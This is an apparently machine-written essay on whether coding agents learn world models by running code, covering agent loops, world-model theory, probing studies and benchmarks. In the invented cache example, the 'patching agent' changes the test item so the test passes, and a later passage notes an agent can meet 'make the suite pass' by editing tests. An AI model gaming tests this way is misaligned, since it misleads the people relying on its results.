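# Do Coding Agents Learn World Models by Running Experiments?

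## Coding agents, feedback and the idea of a world model

A coding agent is a language model placed in a loop where it can read files, edit code, run commands and see the output. Programmers use such agents to fix bugs, add features and work through long jobs with little supervision. In machine learning, a world model is information in a system that lets it predict how its environment will change under different actions. Researchers disagree about whether the loop gives a coding agent a world model. Running code and reading the result is much like doing an experiment, and people learn how things work by experimenting. But an agent could also succeed by knowing a lot about software beforehand and trying things until the tests pass, and to an observer this can look identical to learning from experiments.

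### The loop

OpenAI's Codex is a typical coding agent, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works internally. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model processes this prompt and produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request. To fix a bug, for example, the agent might open the failing test, open the function it exercises, edit a line, run the test, read the error and edit again. Execution feedback is whatever comes back from running code, including test results, error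 messages, logs and printed values.

During this process, the model's context changes, but its weights, the numbers set by training, normally do not. The context is the text the model can see at a given moment, including the record of its earlier actions. Codex keeps every request self-contained, so the harness sends the whole record again each time. Because the record cannot grow forever, Codex replaces it with a shorter version once it passes a set length, a step called compaction. Any detail left out of the shorter version is lost unless it is still saved in a file.

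A harness can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python that implement a loop, one tool (the command line) and a growing list of messages. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public code repositories, it scores in the same range as systems roughly a thousand times its size. So if Mini-SWE-Agent uses a world model, that model is unlikely to be in the harness code.

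Some harnesses have trial and error built in. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, analyzed 13 open-source agents and found five basic loop patterns, with 11 of the agents combining two or more. In one pattern, generate-test-repair, the agent writes a patch, runs the tests and uses the failures to write the next patch. In another, multi-attempt retry, it makes several separate attempts at the task. Neither pattern requires the agent to work out why a patch failed.

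### Predicting the next state

The idea of a world model is older than machine learning. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by running a "small-scale model" of the world and of one's own possible actions. With such a model, an engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it and sending a train across. The model need not look like the thing it represents. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations in the same way the sea does. Craik argued that trying out alternatives in a model takes fewer resources than trying them for real. That argument has less force in software than in bridge-building, because running a test often takes seconds and breaks nothing. Trial and error is therefore a serious rival to a world model as an explanation for a coding agent's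 success, which it never was for bridge-building.

The usual formal version is a probability:

p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the full state of the environment, a is an action, and s′ is the state that follows. A system with a world model can estimate how likely each s′ is, given s and a. For a coding agent, s includes every file, the contents of the database, the running processes, the versions of installed libraries and the clock, while a is an edit or a command. The action is essential because, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a predictor that leaves it out averages over whatever people or programs did in its training data, which makes it a poor guide to what to do next.

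A coding agent sees only an observation, the part of the state s that reaches it, such as forty lines of test output. Two different states can produce the same log, so the agent in Zhu's formulation needs a history h, the sequence of all its observations and actions so far. From h, it can try to predict the next observation after an action a, p(o′ | h, a). It can also hold a belief about the hidden state, p(s | h), which it revises as new output arrives.

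Schmidhuber was already working on this problem in 1990, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*. An agent that sees only part of its environment cannot choose the best action from its current input alone, so he paired a network that chose actions with another that learned to predict the next input from the last input and the action. He also warned that if the first network keeps repeating one action, the second never learns what other actions would have done.

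Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the same year, combined trial and error with planning in a learned model. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a test in a 54-square maze that the program initially knew nothing about. For every real move, the program could rehearse imaginary moves in the model it was building. With no rehearsal, it had learned only the last step before the goal by the middle of its second trip. With 100 rehearsed moves per real one, it generally had the shortest route by its fourth. When Sutton then opened a shortcut in the maze, only the version with a bonus for retrying long-neglected actions found it.

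Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, revived the idea with modern neural networks and a car-racing game. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random driving and trained one network to compress each video frame and another to predict the next compressed frame from the current one, the action and a running memory. A controller with only 867 parameters chose the actions. It averaged 632 points when given only the compressed frames and 906 when also given the predictor's memory. An average of 900 counts as solving the game. In a different game, they trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's simulation, and it also played well in the actual game.

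### A test that fails only when the cache is warm

An invented bug illustrates this in software. An online shop keeps its prices in a database. Looking up a price is slow, so the code saves each result in a cache and reuses it next time. The cache is cold (empty) when the program starts and becomes warm as it fills. One test sets the price of a mug to £8 and checks that the shop shows £8. The test passes when run alone but fails with "expected 8, got 10" when run with all the others. An earlier checkout test had set the mug's price to £10 and looked it up, and the £10 is still in the cache.

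The action (running the price test) and the code are the same in both cases. The outcomes differ because the states differ in a way that doesn't appear in any log. An agent that mistakes the visible code for the whole state will conclude that the test fails at random.

Suppose an agent thinks a stale cache and a random fault that spoils half of all runs are equally likely explanations for a failing price test. It empties the cache just before that test, runs the full suite, and the test passes. A pass was certain if the stale cache was the cause but had only a 50% chance if the random fault was, so the odds move to 2 to 1 in favour of the cache. Five passes in a row would make them 32 to 1. A single failure with an empty cache would have ruled out the stale-cache explanation as it stood. These updates follow Bayes' rule, which an ideal agent also uses to revise its belief about a hidden state.

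Now take three agents, all of which finish with a passing test.

The patching agent rewrites the price function, adds a pause, tries four other things, and finally changes the mug in the test to a teapot. No earlier test has looked up a teapot, so the test passes, and the agent stops without having found out why.

The recipe agent has learned to clear the cache first, and it adds a line that does so. This is real knowledge, and it would fix other tests that fail for the same reason, but the agent cannot tell in advance which tests those are. Clearing the cache can also do harm. If a test checks that a second lookup comes from the cache, clearing it between the two lookups will break the test, and a live shop that cleared its cache before every customer would get little or no benefit from having one.

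The modelling agent has worked out that a lookup saves a copy of the price, and that changing the price in the database doesn't change the copy. It can therefore predict that other tests will fail if they change an item's price after something else has looked that item up. It can also make the less obvious prediction that swapping the order of the two mug tests will make the price test pass but the checkout test fail, because the checkout test will get a stale £8 instead of £10. If a customer complains that the live site is showing yesterday's prices, the agent can already identify the cause and a repair, which is to delete the saved copy whenever a price changes and otherwise leave the cache on.

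Only the modelling agent has a usable world model, meaning one that predicts cases the agent has not seen and serves goals other than the one the agent was pursuing when it learned. In Zhu's notation, a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, has the form π(a | h, g), where g is the goal. "Clear the cache first" is part of a policy, so it may be worthless if the goal changes. The world model, p(o′ | h, a), does not include the goal, because the cache behaves the same way whatever the goal is.

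A usable model can still be incomplete. The modelling agent's two facts don't cover what happens when the cache runs out of room, so the agent will eventually make a wrong prediction. Craik expected such failures in any working model, because a model is an analogy and breaks down somewhere.

### Where a model could sit

A coding agent could hold the facts about the shop's cache in its weights, in its context or in files that it writes.

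The weights come from training on enormous amounts of text, much of it code and discussions of code. Zhu observes that when a training text records actions and their results in order, learning to predict the next word includes learning to predict the results. A language model may well have learned from thousands of examples of stale caches this way, but it will not have learned about this shop's cache unless the shop's code was in the training data.

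The context holds the details of the job, such as the five test runs, the odd £10 and a working note that the cache looks suspicious. A model of the shop that exists only in the context lasts until the session ends or compaction removes it.

Files last beyond a single session. Anthropic's harness for long-running work, as *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes it, has the agent leave progress records and Git commits (saved versions of the code, with messages) for the next session. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex has a memory system, maintained by the agent, that carries knowledge between sessions. An agent could also write a small program that simulates the cache. These files help in a later session only if the agent reads them back into context or runs them.

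*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, also separates feedback that only informs an agent's next move, as part of its context, from feedback that training uses to change its weights. It proposes widening the idea of a world model to cover retrieved memories, stored skills and checks on whether a plan is safe, because an agent can use all of these. This definition makes sense for cataloguing useful tools, but it is too broad for deciding whether an agent can predict. It would include a saved test log, which can't predict anything by itself.

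### Having a model and having learned it

Whether a coding agent has a world model and whether it learned that model by experimenting are separate questions, but people often treat them as one. The distinction rarely came up in older work. Dyna started with no knowledge of its maze, and Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor learned only from random driving, so anything either system could predict about its environment had to come from experience in it.

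A language model starts out with a lot of knowledge. The modelling agent might have read the shop's code, recognised a common mistake and predicted every failure correctly before running a single test. It would then have had a usable world model without learning anything from experiment. Or it might have narrowed the cause to the cache or the database by reading the code, then used one run to decide between them, so that experiment supplied a small but necessary part of the model. The patching agent ran many experiments and formed no model. A good prediction at the end of a session therefore does not show whether the agent learned it from experiments. To find out, we have to compare it with what the agent could predict at the start.

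The best-known critics raise different objections. Although Sutton's Dyna was built around a learned world model, he holds that language models learn to imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. Yann LeCun, whose company develops world models, holds that text provides too little information and that machines must learn to predict the physical world from data such as video. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds that language models lack explicit models of the world that a program can inspect and update. Other researchers interpret recent agent results as evidence that agents do build world models, partly during training and partly while working on tasks.

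Zhu comes close to that last position, describing pretraining as a source of broad knowledge that interaction then grounds and refines. As evidence that pretraining provides such knowledge, Zhu cites Othello-GPT, a language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found internal representations of the game in the model. But Zhu adds that predicting what an action will do is different from producing plausible sequences, and that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions over long interactions or under unfamiliar interventions, which are deliberate changes made to see what follows.

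## What would count as evidence of a world model

A coding agent may not need a world model to repair bugs in hundreds of repositories it has never seen. The most natural argument for a world model is that the agent couldn't do so well without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the standard reply in *Intelligence without representation* (1991), where he argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps looking and reacting doesn't need an internal copy of it. Coding agents can do this more easily than most robots because they can rerun the tests whenever they like.

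### What competence implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) settled one version of this dispute with a proof. In the proof, an agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the full state. It receives a goal, which can be a single condition ("reach state s"), a sequence of conditions, or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

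The agent can be imperfect, with a failure rate δ, meaning its chance of achieving any goal up to some depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 72% of the time. One can calculate the environment's transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) to within a known error from such an agent's choices alone, however it was built or trained.

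The calculation infers a probability from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a flaky test fails 30% of the time when the agent runs it from a particular state of a repository, and we want to recover that figure without asking the agent for it. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action A, then run the test ten times, returning to the same state before each run, and see at most k failures. Or it can take action B, run the test ten times in the same way, and see more than k failures. The first action only commits the agent to a bet. We then raise k one step at a time and record which action the agent takes first.

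| k | Chance of at most k failures | Chance of more than k failures | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | more than k |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | more than k |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | more than k |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | at most k |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | at most k |

A good agent switches branches at k = 3, which gives an estimated failure rate of three out of ten, or 30%. In general, the agent switches at the median number of failures, which is never more than one away from the number of runs times the failure rate. The agent chooses a branch before the first run, so nobody has to run the test, and the agent can't learn the failure rate from the runs. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the whole transition function.

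A worse agent gives a blurrier answer. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take the inferior branch whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so its flip could come anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4. Richens and colleagues prove that with N runs in the bet, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

The paper states the bound in terms of the goal depth n, as √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ). This is the same as the bound in terms of the number of runs N, because each run adds two conditions to the goal (get back to the starting state, see the required outcome) and the opening action adds one, so n = 2N + 1.

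For the flaky test, p(1 − p) is 0.21. If δ = 0.1, the agent's choices on bets of ten runs reveal the failure rate to within 15 percentage points, on bets of 100 runs to within 4.8, and on bets of 1,000 runs to within 1.5. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on bets of 1,000 runs, its choices still reveal the failure rate to within 4.6 points. Poor performance on long tasks can therefore imply as much knowledge as good performance on shorter ones.

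The bound is less informative for rare events, such as failures caused by some race conditions (bugs that depend on the exact timing of two processes). If a test fails once in 1,000 runs, the bound for δ = 0.1 and 100 runs is about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the failure rate. Such an agent's world model might omit the failure.

Richens and colleagues prove separately that the theorem does not extend to agents that only pursue one-step goals. For a goal like "the error is gone after the next action", an agent needs to know which action gives the best chance, but not how good that chance is. If reinstalling a library works 90% of the time and restarting the server works 50% of the time, it should reinstall the library. It should do the same if the figures are 20% and 10%. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's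 choices carry no information about the probabilities. The bets avoid this problem because the agent has to judge one particular probability against k. An agent that always makes the edit most likely to turn the next test green is close to the one-step case, so the proof does not rule out that it works by trial and error.

The same paper tests the extraction method in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then extracted the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the bets. The mean error was 0.171 for the least trained agents on goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most trained ones on goals of depth 600. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the random steps, so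 only the proof supports the claim that an agent built without a model must contain one.

### Chance and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic and sees the full state. These assumptions fit coding agents badly, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and a coding agent never sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both assumptions.

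Randomness in the agent's choices makes the estimate worse. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its branch achieves at least half the best possible success rate whatever the true probability is, so the choices of an agent with δ = 0.5 may reveal nothing about that probability. The extended theorem requires δ below 0.5 and uses the opening action the agent favours. For the flaky test, with δ = 0.1 and 100 runs, the bound widens from 4.8 to 7.4 points.

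Cifuentes also found much simpler bets that work for agents that don't act at random. If the failure rate is 30%, an optimal agent choosing between one run failing and three runs in a row passing will bet on the passes, which have a 34.3% chance. If the bet requires four passes, their chance drops to 24%, so the agent bets on the failure. Those two choices place the failure rate between 27.5% and 31.8%. An agent therefore doesn't need to be good at very many goals for its choices to reveal the environment.

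The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds, for reasons Cifuentes explains. The bets have no time limit, so an agent that can't tell where it is can wander at random until it gets back to the right state, and do as well as it would with any other strategy. It only has to get the first choice right. The goals also still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If they refer to what the agent observes instead, the result can fail. In an environment where all states look alike, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

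Coding agents mostly get goals about output, such as "Make the test suite pass." An agent can achieve that goal by editing the tests, much as the earlier agent swapped a mug for a teapot. "Make the shop charge the right price" is a goal about the true state, but someone has to check that state to know whether the agent has achieved it.

### What the theorem leaves open

To be general in the theorem's sense, an agent must succeed on a family of goals that require different amounts of the same outcome, including outcomes nobody would normally want, such as more than seven failures in ten runs, and no one gives coding agents such tasks. Strong results on one benchmark aren't enough. A bug-fixing score, for example, covers only one kind of goal, however many repositories it comes from. The existing evidence better fits Zhu's weaker claim that good decisions often require a policy to capture relevant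 parts of the environment implicitly, even if it has no explicit model.

Coding agents can also usually try again, whereas the agent in the proof has to commit in advance. A coding agent could therefore get excellent results without starting from an accurate model, by running a command to learn what it does and then choosing well. Brooks's advice works best in this situation and worst when a mistake does serious damage or is permanent, as with a database migration on a live site. A permanent mistake breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, since the agent can't get back to where it started.

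Richens and colleagues note that they prove a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof also doesn't establish where the model came from. A coding agent's choices depend on both its weights and its context, so knowledge from training would satisfy the theorem as well as anything learned during a session. In principle, one could test for this by offering an agent the same bets before and after a session. If the estimates from its choices were accurate both times, the session added nothing to the model.

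An agent can know an environment's transition probabilities without knowing what causes what. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that agents that cope with changes to the environment itself must have learned a causal model. Taken together, the two results imply that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose the length of a queue and a server's memory use always rise at the same moment. An agent can predict both perfectly from past states and still not know whether a patch that shortens the queue will free the memory. This is a serious gap for software because people change it all the time.

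### Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

Researchers with access to a network's internals can look for a world model directly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), which introduced Othello-GPT. They trained the network only on the moves of Othello games, without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to propose legal moves almost always. They then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a game. The probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for probes on an untrained network of the same design.

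A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations. They kept the list of moves the same but changed the activations until the probe showed a disc of the other colour on one square, which changed which moves were legal. Judged against the edited board, the network's proposed moves contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The network was evidently using something very like a board to choose its moves.

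This is strong evidence for a representation of the current state, but much weaker evidence for a world model in the sense used here, because representing the board is different from having a rule for how it changes. Richens and colleagues add that when researchers train a probe on the right answers, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or both. Results also depend on how the researcher describes the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that probes give different results for "black or white" and "mine or yours", although the two descriptions contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. A 2024 analysis of an Othello network found a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover some situations, rather than a single procedure for updating the board.

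The method is also less practical for coding agents. A researcher studying Othello knows in advance what might be on each of the 64 squares, but there is no comparable list of possible states for a repository with a database and six running services. Outsiders also usually can't inspect the weights of the leading models, so most of the evidence about coding agents comes from their behavior.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

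In behavioural tests, an agent may predict well for the wrong reasons. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions through Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map consistent with all the proposals, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others. And when they forced random detours on as few as 1% of turns, a network trained on the shortest routes produced valid journeys only about two-thirds of the time.

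The taxi study checked two properties of a coherent map. Routes that end at the same junction should allow the same continuations, and if two routes end at different junctions, at least one continuation should be possible after one route but not the other. Both properties apply to software. For example, if an agent reaches the same database contents through two different sequences of commands, it should make the same predictions from then on.

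Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test of what a network learns next. They took their example from the history of astronomy, where Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' paths, but Newton's laws also covered forces, masses and objects other than planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) was above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen.

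They then gave the network small new tasks whose answers depended on the Newtonian state, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each of 100 tasks, using 100 examples per task. A network predisposed to learn in terms of Newton's laws should generalise from those few examples based on the Newtonian state. This network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

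The researchers trained the model further to predict gravitational forces, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. On five samples of solar systems they got five different laws, none of which resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a comparison system that received the true state.

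Vafa and colleagues applied the method to Othello as well, using two scores. Let φ(x) be the true board after a sequence of moves x, and let m be the network's prediction after learning a small task D in which equal boards have equal answers. Then

R-IB = E[ m(xᵢ) = m(xⱼ) ], over pairs with φ(xᵢ) = φ(xⱼ)

D-IB = 1 − E[ m(xᵢ) = m(xⱼ) ], over pairs with φ(xᵢ) ≠ φ(xⱼ)

where E is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree, averaged over many tasks. The first score is high if the network treats equal boards alike, and the second if it tells different boards apart. After rescaling, 1 is perfect and 0 means no information. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and 0.624. An untrained copy scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to play legal moves had given the network no advantage at all in learning other things about the board.

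When researchers asked networks trained on Othello to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. They tended to lump together boards that allow the same next moves, which makes sense for networks trained only to predict the next move. A coding agent might similarly track just enough about a system to predict which commands will run without an error.

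These results don't show that transformers can't learn mechanisms, because the networks were small and each was trained on only one kind of data, unlike a language model trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the original failure as real but unexplained, and looks for the cause in inductive biases, the assumptions that make a network more likely to learn one pattern than another. Whatever the cause, the failure matters for testing agents, because an agent could be highly accurate at the kind of prediction it has practised without having a coherent model.

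### Exploring first and getting the task afterwards

Those networks all learned from records that somebody else had prepared, without doing any experiments. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a protocol in which the agent has to find things out for itself. The agent first explores an environment with no goal and no reward. It can take as long as it likes and return to the initial state at any time. It knows what type of task will follow, but not the details. Then it gets a task in a version of the environment that the testers may have altered, and its score depends only on what it does there.

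AutumnBench puts this into practice with 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 cells by 16, whose coloured objects follow rules that the agent has to discover. Some imitate plant growth or sandcastles, while others are like Atari games. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- Masked-frame prediction: the agent sees a sequence of frames with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
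- Change detection: one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the agent has to report when.
- Planning: the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer reset.

The researchers tested 517 people and five language models from 2025. The human score was 90.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. In a later check, Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, scored 39.9%, the average of 55.8% for planning, 44.2% for masked frames and 19.8% for change detection. Opus 4.6 is now several releases old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do.

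For the human score of 90.2%, the researchers used the 80th-percentile result among the twenty people who attempted each problem, rather than the average, to allow for participants who weren't trying. On a pass-or-fail problem, this gives humans a pass whenever roughly a fifth of them succeed. Each model had a single attempt. The gap between humans and models is large enough that it probably wouldn't disappear with a fairer comparison.

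Warrier and colleagues also ran two artificial agents, and both make the scores harder to interpret. One pressed buttons at random. Given up to 1,000 steps, it reached the planning goal with an average probability of 0.40, and it always succeeded in nine of the worlds, so a model's success in those worlds is no evidence that it understood anything. The other agent had a perfect world model, the actual program behind each world, but still did worse than the people on all three types of task. When planning, it could search only ten moves ahead. An agent can therefore score low because it uses a good world model badly.

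More revealing, to my mind's eye at least of any experimenter, is what the participants did before the task arrived.

People reset the world at least once in every environment, and afterwards tended to repeat most of their previous actions with a small variation. Their action sequences before and after a reset had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical. The 2025 models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also triggered more of each world's rules while exploring (92.5%, compared with 69% to 83% for the models). For four of the five models, triggering more rules correlated modestly but significantly with a higher score (0.31 to 0.40).

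The models also had trouble with contrary evidence. Some recognised during the test that what they were seeing contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still used it. None of the models was a coding agent. They received the grid as lists of colour names and chose one action at a time. An agent that could write a program to check its ideas against everything it had seen might do considerably better.

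### Tying the model to the experiments

AutumnBench measures whether an agent ends up with a usable model. Its unusual rules make prior knowledge less helpful, but not useless, since an agent that already knows how sand falls has an advantage in a world of sandcastles. To show that the model came from the experiments, researchers need comparisons that vary only what the agent could learn from running them. For example, a coding agent might have to get a set of jobs to finish on time using a made-up scheduler with forty undocumented rules about which jobs run when.

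The easiest control is to record predictions before each run. The agent writes down what it expects to see, with a probability, and the harness stores this where the agent can't change it. Explanations given after the result are weak evidence, because a language model can produce a fluent one for any outcome. Probabilities also make scoring fairer. If a test fails 30% of the time, an agent that always predicts a pass is right 70% of the time, which looks quite good. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. An agent that is always certain of a pass scores 0.30, while one that gives a 30% chance of failure scores 0.21.

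If the predictions are accurate from the first run, the agent already had its model or got it by reading the code. If they start poor and improve, including for commands unlike any it has tried, it has learned something general from the session. Improvement only on repeated commands suggests that it is looking up old results. If it finishes the task while its predictions stay poor, it has succeeded by trial and error. The agent picks its own runs and may increasingly choose ones that are easy to predict, so researchers can copy the session at intervals, ask the copy a fixed set of questions and then discard it. Having to make predictions may also push the agent into modelling the scheduler, so some agents should do the task without making predictions.

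Comparing the agent with a copy that gets no feedback shows how much the results of its runs contributed to its world model. The copy gets the same files and the same budget for thinking but can't see what its commands do, much as in studies of program repair that ban execution. If the copy answers the final questions equally well, the runs added nothing to the first agent's world model, even if it did dozens of them. If the copy also completes fewer tasks, the runs helped the first agent catch slips in its own code, but it learned nothing about the scheduler from them. If the copy answers the questions worse, the feedback supplied information that the agent couldn't get by reading.

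An agent could benefit from feedback without being good at experimenting. Giving a second agent the first agent's logs helps separate the two. The second agent reads every command and result but runs nothing itself. If it predicts as well as the first, the knowledge was in the results, and choosing the runs gave the first agent no extra benefit. If it does worse, the first agent may have gained from testing its own expectations, or the log may lack the reasoning the first agent used to interpret the results. Adding the first agent's notes to the log would help distinguish these explanations.

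Researchers can also do the reverse and give the same reader logs from different experimenters, such as a skilled person, a coding agent and a program that issues random commands. If the reader learns as much from the random log as from the agent's, the agent's choice of experiments added little. In AutumnBench, this comparison would show whether the models scored badly because they explored too little or because they misread what they found. The correlation between rules triggered and score can't settle that. The researchers computed it separately for each model, across worlds, so it may only mean that worlds whose rules are easy to trigger also have easier tasks.

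Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to control for, because nobody can list everything that a language model has read. One way to control for it is to use rules that contradict it. For example, a scheduler might make jobs with higher priority numbers wait longer, or restart the previous job when one is cancelled. An agent that relies on what schedulers usually do will make confident and specific mistakes. If it correctly predicts the effects of these rules in situations it never tried, it must have learned them from this environment, as long as neither the code nor the documentation reveals them. An agent that is right only in situations it has already seen has learned exceptions to its old model without replacing it.

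Failure with reversed rules is harder to interpret, because an agent might fail there and still learn well where it has no expectations. Giving up a well-supported belief takes more evidence than forming a new one. A version of the scheduler with arbitrary rules, neither familiar nor reversed, would show whether the agent can learn rules it has no expectations about. Games with invented rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, come close to such a test.

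## How much running code adds to reading it

An agent learns something from running a program only if it couldn't already predict the result. Recent models can predict a lot just by reading the source code, so on many tasks agents have less to learn from experiments than one would expect from the number of test runs in a typical log.

### Predicting the output

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this skill. A model gets a Python function of 3 to 13 lines and an input, and has to give the exact output without running the code. On the 800 functions, Code Llama 34B got 46% right, and GPT-4 got 81% when it reasoned step by step. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured 93% to 98% for o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which all reason at length before answering. Training on execution traces can also raise the scores of smaller models.

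These predictions depend partly on the text around the code. Lam and colleagues added comments with plausible but false hints about what a program would return. On 479 questions about solutions written by people, o3-mini's accuracy at its high reasoning setting fell from 100% to 72%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by less than one percentage point. Comments don't change what a program does, so running each program once would have corrected those mistakes.

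CRUXEval's functions also finish quickly. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. Each case has two inputs, one of which makes the program run longer. The best of seven model settings, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, predicted 93.0% of outputs correctly for the shorter runs and 77.0% for the longer ones. It did worse when asked for the values of several variables partway through a loop (65.5%) or just after it (63.5%). At minimum reasoning effort, the same model got about 25% of all the questions right, compared with 75% at high effort.

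One of the programs goes through a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. The short input, 00110, takes five passes through the loop. The long input, "01" repeated 501 times, takes 1,002 passes and gives a total of 251,502. A model could trace every pass, or it could use a pattern. The odd-numbered passes add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, and every even-numbered pass adds 2, so the total is 250,500 + 1,002. A model that uses the pattern can also predict the total for a million repetitions, which a model that traces the loop can't realistically do. Both get the same mark on the long input, and so does a model that has memorized the contest problem.

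Chen and colleagues warn that their longer inputs also change which branches a program takes and how long the answer is, so length alone doesn't explain the drop from 93% to 77%. Their hardest cases came from a single routine in NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. The best of the seven settings produced 6 correct answers to 120 questions about the routine, and the other six produced none. One routine can't represent all library code, but an agent with a command line could have answered all 120 questions by running the routine.

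### Finding a fault with and without a debugger

A programmer can often find where a program goes wrong without knowing every value it computes. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, tested this with models from October 2026. They planted 610 single-line faults, such as a number off by one or the wrong variable, in 144 Python solutions to LeetCode puzzles. They then rewrote the faulty programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables, adding dead code or restructuring loops. This produced 3,022 programs that looked less like the models' training data.

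Three agents, based on OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, had to name the faulty line. They always got the description of the puzzle, but never the tests. In the first setting they had no tools. In the second they could run short scripts of their own or use a debugger, which pauses a program so that the user can step through it and inspect its variables. In the third they had the same tools and an instruction to gather evidence from them before answering. On the transformed programs, the results were:

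| Agent | No tools | Tools optional | Tools encouraged | Tokens, encouraged vs. no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 27.0 times |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 14.7 times |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 18.4 times |

On the original programs, the agents found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults without tools. On the transformed programs, encouraging the agents to use the tools removed more than 60% of Luna's and Qwen's errors, but there were few errors to remove.

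When the tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of sessions on transformed programs. Sol ran a script in nearly every session, although it had almost no errors to correct. Luna used no tool in 88% of its sessions and still got most of the benefit. Nearly half of Luna's improvement in this setting came from sessions in which it ran nothing, so some of the improvement can't be due to evidence from running code.

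Running code helps agents rule out lines that only look faulty. Luna and Qwen lost the most accuracy when the rewriting restructured loops and put double negations around conditions. In about 70% of their new errors on these programs, they blamed a doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The agents knew that each program contained one fault, and a stray negation looks like one, but running the program shows that the two negations cancel out.

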